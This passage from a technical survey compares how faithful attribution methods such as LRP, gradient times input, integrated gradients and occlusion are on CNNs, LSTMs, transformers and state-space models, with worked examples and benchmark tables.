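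The score may also drop because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, notes that some maps computed at a network's final layer have a grid-like pattern, and that deleting pixels in that pattern disrupts the prediction even if the map locates the object poorly.

The ranking of attribution methods can depend on how many pixels the experimenter removes, because their curves can cross, and a single summary number can hide this. Ancona and colleagues show such a crossing for a picture of the digit 0 and a network with sigmoid units. They compare integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel alone is set to zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranks highest changes the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals the pixels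 chosen by integrated gradients have the larger effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) runs pixel flipping with inpainting on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, where the curve for integrated gradients has by far the steepest initial drop and then flattens.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues explain the crossing curves by a difference in what the methods measure. Occlusion describes each pixel in isolation, while integrated gradients better capture the effect of many pixels together. To test this systematically, they define a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the change in the score when those features become zero:

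$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[S=0]}) .$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. Occlusion has Sensitivity-1 by definition.

In the small network, removing $x_1$ alone lowers the score by 4, removing $x_2$ alone lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 5. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires attributions of 4 and 0, but Sensitivity-2 requires a total of 5, so no attributions can meet both requirements. Integrated gradients gives 5.5 and −0.5, which meets only Sensitivity-2, and the basic rule gives 6 and 0, which meets neither.

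Ancona and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 4. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and occlusion all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. Their proof relies on every nonlinear model having two features whose joint removal changes the score by something other than the sum of their separate effects, which one score per feature cannot represent. This step is slightly too strong, because the model $x_1^2 + x_2$ is nonlinear but has no such pair, and occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ on it. Gradient times input fails there because it assigns $2x_1^2$ to the first input. So interaction between features, rather than nonlinearity alone, makes a perfect result impossible for every method with one score per feature.

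Since no method can be perfect, they measure how close each comes. For a given input and $n$, they draw 100 random sets of $n$ features and compute the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in the score. They average the correlation over 1,000 inputs and repeat the procedure for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

Scaling the whole map by a positive factor does not change the correlation. Neither does adding a constant to every attribution, because all sets have the same number of features. A map can therefore have the wrong total and still reach a correlation of 1, so the measure does not test conservation. Unlike pixel flipping, it does use more than the order of the features.

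### The first comparison on photographs

Samek and colleagues tested two convolutional classifiers, one trained on objects from ImageNet and the other on scenes from MIT Places. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes. In each image, they replaced the 100 most relevant 9×9-pixel squares, one at a time, with random values, covering 15.7% of the image in total. They repeated this ten times with new random values. They used random values so that a region would count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score.

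They compared LRP with the size of the gradient and with deconvolution, a backward pass that sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. Within LRP, the epsilon rule did slightly better than α2β1, with settings taken from the 2015 paper without tuning.

The comparison put the gradient at a disadvantage. Samek and colleagues took its norm over the colour channels, which removes the sign. A region that lowers the score can therefore rank near the top, and replacing it raises the score. The gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas the test makes drastic ones. The comparison did not include gradient times input or integrated gradients, so it cannot show whether LRP is better than either.

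AOPC values from different networks are not comparable, because a higher AOPC can mean a better network instead of a better map. As one network trained on CIFAR-10, its AOPC and performance rose together.

### Sensitivity-n on twelve networks

Ancona and colleagues included gradient times input and integrated gradients in their tests. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, each in four versions with different nonlinearities. They also tested a convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10, a pre-trained Inception V3, and two networks that classify IMDB film reviews by sentiment, one fully connected and one LSTM. For the epsilon rule, they included the bias in the denominators and used an $\varepsilon$ small enough to neglect.

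The epsilon rule failed on the MNIST networks with sigmoid and softplus units, as one would expect from its huge factors near zero. These networks classified 98.1% to 98.8% of the test digits correctly, about as many as the ReLU and tanh networks, so poor training cannot explain the failure.

Occlusion had the highest correlation for the smallest sets, but this fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing effects that involve many features. But on Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong. On the fully connected IMDB network, all methods agreed and had nearly perfect correlations for almost every $n$. That network has one hidden layer and apparently treats each word almost independently, so it is close to the linear case of Proposition 4.

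Ancona and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero, but they had scaled the MNIST images so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1. Zero is therefore mid-grey, and "removing" a background pixel turns it grey. The images for CIFAR-10 and Inception V3 also ranged from −1 to 1. This does not by itself favour one method over another, since integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used the same zero as their baseline, but the results measure the effect of replacing pixels with grey, which is different from removing a stroke.

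Ancona and colleagues' results for the LSTM are the least reliable. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) consider them inconclusive for LRP because Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary gradient where gates multiply signals, which breaks conservation.

### Arithmetic and film reviews with LSTMs

Arras and colleagues designed a task where the right attributions are known. An LSTM reads a sequence of number pairs. Two of the pairs have a number in the first position and zero in the second, and all the others have zero in the first position and a number in the second. The network must output the sum of the numbers in those two pairs or, in a second version, the earlier number minus the later one. The attributions should then equal the two numbers, with a minus sign for the later one in the subtraction task, and be zero everywhere else.

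For each version, they trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell on sequences of 4 to 10 pairs and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 pairs. They applied the epsilon rule to weighted sums and compared several rules for the gates, including signal-take-all, the equal split, and a proportional rule that divides relevance between gate and signal according to their values.

They also tested the methods on real text, using a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. Starting from correctly classified sentences, they deleted up to three words in order of relevance and measured how far accuracy fell. They scaled the result so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words whose removal most lowers the predicted probability scores 100.

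The table shows correlations in percent for the arithmetic tasks, where the ideal values are 100, 100 and −100. It also shows the scaled result for the reviews.

| Method | Addition, first number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100.0 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 66 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 97 |
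| LRP, equal split | 29.0 | 7.7 | −28.9 | −3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 92 |

Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits each state into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to the rest. Like occlusion, it passes the addition test but fails the subtraction test, where the network has to track which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails because it again gives the LSTM an unfamiliar input, a sequence with only one marked number.

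The equal split probably does poorly because of the LSTM's memory. At every step, a gate multiplies the old memory, and the rule gives half of the relevance to that gate. After seven steps, less than 1% is left on the path through the memory, and the rest has gone to gates, which pass much of it to irrelevant numbers. LRP passes relevance back through a nonlinearity regardless of its slope. Gradient times input multiplies by the slope, so it avoids this problem when a gate is almost fully open or closed and the slope of its sigmoid is close to zero.

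The arithmetic test is easier for gradient times input than most real tasks, because a sum or difference is linear in the two numbers and gradient times input is correct on linear functions. Arras and colleagues call the task a necessary but insufficient requirement. The test also uses the smallest possible LSTM. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, signal-take-all does worse with more memory cells, possibly because the network then also stores the numbers in its gates, which this rule ignores.

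On the reviews, signal-take-all clearly beats gradient times input. The scale measures success by agreement with occlusion, since both the test and occlusion involve deleting words and measuring the effect on the output. But LRP reaches 97 with one backward pass, without deleting anything. In the opposite test, which starts from misclassified sentences and deletes the words that count most against the true class, signal-take-all scores 49 and gradient times input scores 31.

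The gate rule may matter more than the treatment of nonlinearities. Arras and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poerner and others in which DeepLIFT's rescale rule, combined with signal-take-all, did as well as LRP. This result is plausible because an LSTM's signals usually pass through tanh, where LRP and zero-baseline DeepLIFT use the same factor if there are no biases.

### Pictures with a known answer

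*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) applies the same idea to images. Its dataset contains 10,000 computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, and the program that drew the picture also supplies that object's exact pixels.

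Two measures compare a relevance map with the location of the object. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the object. If the object covers K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie on it. For example, in a picture of four pixels, the object might cover two pixels with relevances of 6 and 1, while the other two have relevances of 2 and 1. The mass accuracy is then 7/10. The two most relevant pixels have relevances of 6 and 2, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 1/2.

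The network uses four convolutional layers for the picture and an LSTM for the question, followed by fully connected layers. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table shows the average results on its correct answers.

| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 with the z-B rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
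| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A target object covers 2.6% of the picture on average, so a map with evenly spread relevance would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Integrated gradients put as little relevance on the background as LRP does, but they score lower because they put more on the wrong objects. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, is at a disadvantage because that layer has only 7×7 positions in this network, each about as large as a target.

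Arras and colleagues used the simple questions themselves to choose the best variant of each method and the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. LRP had more variants to choose from than most of the other methods. The choice of variant could also matter more than the choice of method. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27 with a black baseline, and the 0.71 in the table required a baseline with the average colour. The selected variants ranked in nearly the same order on complex questions, which involve several objects. Measured on the objects that a question singles out, LRP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.67 and gradient times input 0.39.

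An object mask is a valid standard for a relevance map only if the network relies on the masked object. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", apparently because it had relied on a small brown cylinder instead. Every method got a mass accuracy of zero on this question, although a map that highlights the cylinder describes the network correctly. Arras and colleagues therefore leave out questions that the network answers wrongly. Even when the answer is correct, the object's shadow could help the network recognise its shape, and the masks exclude shadows.

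High accuracy also does not show that a map explains the answer rather than the question. In a similar experiment, Sixt and Landgraf found no visible difference between α1β0 maps for the right answer and for a wrong one.

Some earlier tests had led to the opposite ranking. Grad-CAM had done better than guided backpropagation in randomisation tests. In Remove and Retrain, experimenters delete the most relevant pixels from every image and train a new network on the result. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had done no better than random guesses in this test. Arras and colleagues object that both tests change the network, so the network being tested is no longer the one whose decision the map explains. The CLEVR-XAI test keeps the network and its inputs unchanged, but it uses artificial pictures.

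### Gaps that the equivalence can explain

When a study of a ReLU network reports a gap between the epsilon rule and gradient times input, either a premise of their equivalence fails, such as a tiny $\varepsilon$ or biases in the denominators, or the programs process the maps differently. These are the settings of the four main studies:

| Study | Nonlinearity | LRP rules | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
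| Samek and colleagues, photographs | ReLU | ε = 0.01, ε = 100, α2β1 | Missing from the printed formulas |
| Ancona and colleagues | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | Negligible ε | In the denominators |
| Arras and colleagues, LSTMs | Tanh, sigmoid gates | Small ε with a gate rule | In the denominators |
| Arras and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI | ReLU on the image side | α1β0 with z-B, ε = 0.001 | In the denominators, only the positive part for α1β0 |

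In the photograph study, the map for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would be close to gradient times input if most pre-activations are much larger than 0.01 and the program kept the biases in the denominators. In that case, its lead over the gradient norm would come from keeping the gradient's sign and multiplying by the input, which a user can do without LRP. This would not explain why α2β1 also beat the gradient.

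The equivalence implies that the epsilon rule and gradient times input should produce identical curves on the ReLU networks of Ancona and colleagues, who report that the two methods are equivalent there. This agreement is a check on the code, but it does not make either method more credible.

In the CLEVR-XAI study, Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule "performed very poorly" when used in every layer, and they suggest that it suits text better than images. But gradient times input also did badly (the 0.43 in the table is for a variant that squares the gradient), and the two results reflect the same failure. The path from the picture to the output contains only ReLU layers, weighted sums and batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the two methods should give nearly the same map.

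The equivalence also suggests a possible cause. Arras and colleagues expect gradient times input to improve if the images are centred, because the grey background would then have values near zero and receive almost no relevance. Centring should also help the uniform epsilon rule. The improvement would come from preparing the images differently, not from explaining the network better.

By contrast, the gap between 97 and 66 on the film reviews is consistent with the theory. An LSTM has tanh units and multiplies signals, so two premises of the equivalence fail. Arras and colleagues use this gap to correct the claim that LRP and gradient times input are equivalent in general, which they find in Shrikumar and colleagues, among others. Sarpong and Commey restrict the equality to ReLU networks without biases. This restriction is stricter than necessary when the denominators include the biases,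 but it is safer for a reader who does not know how a program treats them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have not settled which method is most faithful. Sarpong and Commey note that studies on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

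Grad-CAM and its relatives do poorly in one test and well in another. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies a deletion test to ResNet-18, using attributions that randomised smoothing has made provably stable under small changes to the image. At the input layer, LRP and RISE, which averages the network's output over many randomly masked copies of the image, cause the steepest drop in confidence, and Grad-CAM causes the smallest. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. RISE again does best, with a faithfulness score of 0.532, but Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, is close behind at 0.502. Integrated gradients score 0.313 and the plain gradient 0.296.

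Objects in ImageNet photographs often fill much of the picture, so a coarse map loses less there than on the small objects of CLEVR-XAI. RISE has a different advantage because it covers parts of the image and measures the output, much as the tests do. However, it takes 16.6 seconds per map, compared with 0.1 for integrated gradients. The VGG-16 comparison includes neither LRP nor gradient times input, so readers cannot use the equivalence to infer a result for LRP's basic rule.

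*Feature salience* (2026) compares attribution maps with two baselines that do not use the network, the output of an edge-detection filter and the image itself. Most earlier studies lack this control. If an attribution method does no better than these baselines, its map may only be reproducing the image. The methods tested include integrated gradients, the epsilon rule with the default settings of the software library Captum, and α2β1. The study concludes that a feature's salience drives explanations, not how informative the feature is for the task. This fits the observation by Kindermans and colleagues that part of the crispness of a basic-rule map comes from the image.

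Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP rules on VGG-16, where the basic rule equals gradient times input. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, at least 13 times as much as the maps of the other rules, which changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. This is expected, because the basic rule's map jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. However, the test measures stability rather than faithfulness, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable without being faithful.

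They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be positive or negative. On this network, the basic rule no longer equals gradient times input, and the z-plus rule loses part of the output. The highest faithfulness came from a new variant of the alpha-beta rule that sets the weights separately for each neuron. The more active a neuron is relative to the most active one in its layer, the more of its relevance goes to the contributions that raised its activation. The rest goes to those that lowered it. When an active neuron has positive relevance, inputs that lowered its activation therefore also get positive relevance, as they did with α = β = 1/2 in the original notation. A map can thus do well in a feature-removal test and still give some contributions the wrong sign.

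## Faithfulness tests on transformers and state-space models

The basic LRP rule and gradient times input give the same map on a ReLU network, so comparing them tests only the software. In a transformer, attention, normalisation and gates make the maps from LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients differ, so one method can score higher than the others on a faithfulness test.

The developers of the LRP rules for transformers ran the first tests themselves, and each new method did best in its own developers' comparison. Arras and colleagues summarise these tests in their 2025 comparison of methods for language models. Ali and colleagues found that LRP with constant attention weights (CP-LRP) did better than gradient times input and several attention-based methods. Achtibat and colleagues then found that AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the attention weights, did better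 than CP-LRP and a range of attention-based and gradient-based methods. The early CP-LRP code also used the ordinary gradient in the feed-forward nonlinearities, so its results do not quite reflect the full method.

### LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the same models

Several later studies measure faithfulness by removing features once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, then subtracting the area under the first score curve from the area under the second. In the small network at (2, 1), the scores average 2 when $x_1$ is removed first and 3.33 when $x_2$ is removed first. A map that ranks $x_1$ higher therefore gets 1.33, a map with the opposite ranking gets −1.33, and random rankings average zero.

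*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to transformers that read the gene activity of a single cell. Cell2Sentence turns a cell into a list of gene names, sorted by activity, and feeds the list to a language model. scGPT represents each gene and its activity as one token. A linear classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type, and the attributions explain the classifier's logit.

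Lee and Millan Arias ran the same kind of test on the image classifier ViT-B/16 with 1,000 images, replacing four 16×16-pixel patches at a time with blurred ones. You et al. ran it on BERT models that classify film reviews by sentiment, using single sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB. Scores are comparable only within a row, and a dash means the study did not include the method.

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Random |
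|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | 1.283 | 1.198 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 0.013 |
| Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | 0.945 | 1.085 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| scGPT | 5.140 | 4.948 | 0.268 | −1.576 | −0.008 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.46 | – | −0.003 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| BERT, SST | 0.83 | 0.79 | – | 0.12 | – |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.36 | 6.75 | – | −0.72 | – |

An LRP variant has the best score in every row, by a wide margin except for Cell2Sentence on Pythia-410M, where integrated gradients come close. Gradient times input scores near or below random on three of the four models with a result. Its score of −0.600 on Pythia-410M is too far from zero to be noise alone. Reversing that map's ranking would change the score to +0.600, so the map contains information about the model but tends to rank the genes in reverse order.

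Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP consistently performs better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also combined scGPT with a second network that predicts how a cell responds when a gene is altered. Switching between the AttnLRP and CP-LRP attention rules in the second network hardly changed the gene ranking, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of collecting the relevance.

Some details of these tests favour LRP. The single-cell study used the same measure to choose the LRP rules for each model, and its first author also led the work on MambaLRP. The ViT test scored each patch by the highest relevance among its pixels. A noisy map has high values almost everywhere, so this choice probably hurts gradient times input more than LRP.

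DynamicLRP, the method of Lee and Millan Arias, also scored 1.46 on ViT-B/16. They set its rules to imitate AttnLRP's vision settings, including skipping the softmax, so the tie mainly shows that the program works. On the convolutional network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and an established LRP toolbox scored 1.69. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.50, so a gradient method came much closer to LRP on VGG16 than on ViT-B/16.

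In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison from outside the group that developed LRP, although they also test their own method. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) passes the output direction for one word backwards through a transformer while holding activations and normalisation scales constant. It uses the same linearised softmax as the closely related AttnLRP. By default, it gives half the weight to an attention head's values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same proportions that AttnLRP's equal splits produce.

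The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removed tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. One run removed the most relevant tokens, and another removed all the others. The table shows the difference between the areas under the two runs' curves for the probability of the correct next word.

| Method | Factual statements (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
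| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Gradient times input is again no better than chance on two of the three tasks. Integrated gradients does clearly better, but not as well as averaging the attention weights. The table contains no other LRP variant, so it supports the general approach more than any particular rule.

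LTP is also far from conserving relevance. On 200 of the factual statements, the sum of its attributions differed from the target logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size, compared with 101% for gradient times input. Jantsch and colleagues trace the loss to the softmax, whose bias terms absorb about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. LTP's good result in the removal test therefore does not depend on its attributions summing to the logit.

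### Integrated gradients and normalisation

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness on all of these models, at least when computed exactly, so their erratic results must have another cause, which probably includes normalisation. In the small network without the bias of $h_2$, and with RMSNorm between the hidden layer and the output, the input (2, 1) gives hidden activations of 1 and 4 and a score of $6/\sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.06$. Multiplying both inputs by any positive $t$ leaves the score unchanged, except extremely close to zero, where the small constant $\eta$ in the denominator matters. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, about 95% of the rise from 0 to 2.06 happens in the first thousandth of the line from the zero baseline to the input.

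On the rest of the line the score is flat, but the gradient is not zero. It satisfies

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = \frac{1}{t}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

so it is very large near the baseline. Gradient times input gives 0.85 to $x_1$ and −0.85 to $x_2$. Integrating the growing gradient magnifies this pattern, and the exact integrated gradients are 8.56 and −6.50. They add up to 2.06, but each is several times as large as the score. They also depend on $\eta$. Raising it to $10^{-5}$ changes them to 7.58 and −5.52, although the score hardly moves.

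A numerical approximation can miss the rise altogether. With the gradient evaluated at the midpoints of 50 equal steps, the attributions are 4.98 and −4.98, which add up to zero. LRP with a constant scale gives 2.06 and 0.

The problem can be less severe in a real transformer, where skip connections carry signals past the normalisation layers, or with a nonzero baseline, which moves the integration path away from the origin. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison because it requires extra computation and a choice of baseline.

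### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject-verb agreement can be used to test attributions because the relevant word is known. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", not "cabinet". Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 samples of real text in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used only the samples where the model chose correctly, explained the difference between the logits of the two forms, and checked whether the attributions pointed to the subject.

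Besides CP-LRP and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions forwards through the attention layers but not back through the feed-forward layers. The table gives the fraction of samples in which at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
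| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on the Llama models, but ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, where CP-LRP also outperforms AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues cannot explain why the ranking changes between such similar architectures. Two of them helped develop AttnLRP, which makes its weaker result on GPT-2 more credible.

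On GPT-2 small, gradient times input finds the subject less often than random guessing. On BERT base, the size of the gradient, which ignores signs and the input values, ties with AttnLRP. So BERT's gradients contain information about the subject, and multiplying them by the embeddings seems to destroy most of it.

On average, no method placed more than 41% of the positive relevance on the subject. The maps may be at fault, but the models may also use other words in the sentence. Another measure required positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else. Gradient times input scored highest on it, at 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method scored below the chance level of 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is unsuitable, because a useful map can assign positive relevance to words outside the subject.

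The scores depend on the annotations as well as the measure. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. With those annotations, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, where 1 would mean that a subject token always ranked first. With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

### Answers, positions and genes

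Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on question answering, where the model marks a span of text as its answer. On the SQuADv2 dataset, the token with the highest relevance was inside the model's answer span in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. They compare these results with the 94% that Achtibat and colleagues reported for AttnLRP, but the two studies score the answers differently.

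This test also has no results for gradient times input or integrated gradients, and the task may be easy for attribution methods. A model that marks a span typically scores each position from the final vector at that position, and skip connections link this vector directly to the token's own embedding. The answer is therefore likely to receive high relevance even if words in the question determined the choice.

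Bakish and colleagues tested whether assigning relevance to token positions improves the maps, comparing their method only with AttnLRP. On a Llama-2-7B model trained on IMDB reviews, they added tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the activation curve (higher is better) and under the squared-error curve (lower is better).

| Method | Activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
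| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.79 |
| Both combined | 0.796 | 6.52 |
| Both combined, without separate positive totals per layer | 0.759 | 7.12 |

The combined method improves on AttnLRP here and in most of the other tests. On Llama-3-8B without further training, it lowered the error on multiple-choice questions from 66.4 to 61.3, but on next-word prediction it raised the activation score only from 0.559 to 0.562. On the vision transformer DeiT, it did better in every comparison that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant first. Bakish and colleagues claim a 51% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure is for the version that uses only positional relevance. The full method reduced the error by 39%.

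The last row of the table shows that without separate totals of positive relevance for each layer, the method has a lower activation score than AttnLRP. With rotary encodings, a token's positional relevance is half of the relevance that reaches its rotated query and key. The improvement may therefore come from adding up positive relevance at the queries and keys of every layer, whether or not that relevance is related to position. Adding up AttnLRP's query and key relevance in the same way would be a suitable control.

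The single-cell study shows another difficulty with using known answers, since a map that is faithful to a flawed model can disagree with them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells from a network of genes whose connections they knew, and trained a model to predict how the cells respond to an altered gene. The relevance of the altered gene's activity recovered the direct connections only slightly better than chance and did not recover the direction of the effects. But the model had learned the network imperfectly. Relevance for the input that marks which gene was altered agreed with the true network about as well as the model's predictions did. This relevance also matched the effect of deleting that input, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

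### Leave-one-out

You et al. blame AttnLRP's poor agreement with leave-one-out on two of its rules, the one that splits relevance equally between the factors of a product and the one for softmax, and they test each rule in a different model.

To test the equal split, they trained a linear-attention network on handwritten digits and compared the two ways of grouping its multiplications. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both groupings, and these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's maps for the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. This confirms that the grouping affects AttnLRP. But the grouping does not explain the poor agreement with leave-one-out, since integrated gradients does not depend on it and also agrees poorly. These results come from one small network with an accuracy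 of 85%.

For the softmax, they compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT. These are the average correlations with leave-one-out:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

CP-LRP more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest this is because longer reviews contain more correlated features. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP both skips that rule and gives all the relevance to the values instead of splitting it equally between the attention weights and the values. Keeping the equal split but stopping the relevance at the attention weights would separate the two changes.

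They then switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in different subsets of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing only the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than changing all of them, while changing only the first six raised it to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. The correlation was highest, at 0.30, when they changed the first seven, eight or nine layers, and it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when they changed only the last two.

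Leave-one-out may not be the right standard. You and colleagues also ran the removal test on tokens ranked by their leave-one-out scores. This ranking scored 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB, compared with 0.83 and 6.36 for AttnLRP. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token by definition, but it predicts the effect of removing many tokens less well than LRP does. The two tests also rank the LRP variants differently on SST, where AttnLRP does slightly better in the removal test but CP-LRP agrees much more closely with leave-one-out.

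The standard also depends on how one removes a token. You et al. mask it, so the softmax shifts its attention to the remaining tokens. In the earlier example of two tokens with values 4 and 8 and attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 5. Masking the first token raises the output to 8, so its leave-one-out score is −3, while the second token's score is 1. Setting each token's value to zero in turn, without changing the weights, gives scores of 3 and 2, the same as CP-LRP. No rule that holds the attention weights constant can account for the shift in attention that masking causes.

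You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, much as LRP users merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer, but they do not offer a tested replacement.

### State-space models

There is less evidence for state-space models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues evaluated MambaLRP with the same difference between removal curves and reported that it did better than the competing methods. DynamicLRP also covers Mamba, but Lee and Millan Arias did not test how faithful its maps are for that model.

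A test for these models should include inputs that act mainly by changing what the model retains from earlier inputs. In the earlier three-step example, MambaLRP's rule gives the last input a relevance of 1 even if that input halves the memory coefficient $A_3$. In that case, removing the input raises the output from 3 to 4, so its leave-one-out score is −1. The rule therefore assigns positive relevance to an input that lowers the output.

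### Relevance of internal components

Researchers who want to know how a model works often ask which attention heads or neurons matter, not which inputs. The standard test is activation patching. It replaces a component's activation $a$ with the value $a'$ from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single gradient:

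$$\Delta f \approx (a' - a)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

When $a'$ is zero, this is gradient times input with the opposite sign. *RelP* (2025) proposes relevance patching, which replaces the derivative by the factor that LRP passes back to the component. On a ReLU network with the basic rule, the two estimates are identical. They differ where LRP modifies the gradient, for example at a normalisation layer. The original small network with RMSNorm before the output has hidden activations of 1 and 3 and a score of 2.24. Setting one hidden neuron to zero gives:

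| Neuron set to zero | True change | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −0.82 | −0.67 | −0.89 |
| $h_2$ | +0.59 | +0.67 | −1.34 |

Relevance patching is closer for $h_1$ but has the wrong sign for $h_2$. Removing $h_2$ shrinks the scale so much that the score rises, and LRP misses this effect because it holds the scale constant. This problem should be much smaller in the wide layers of a language model.

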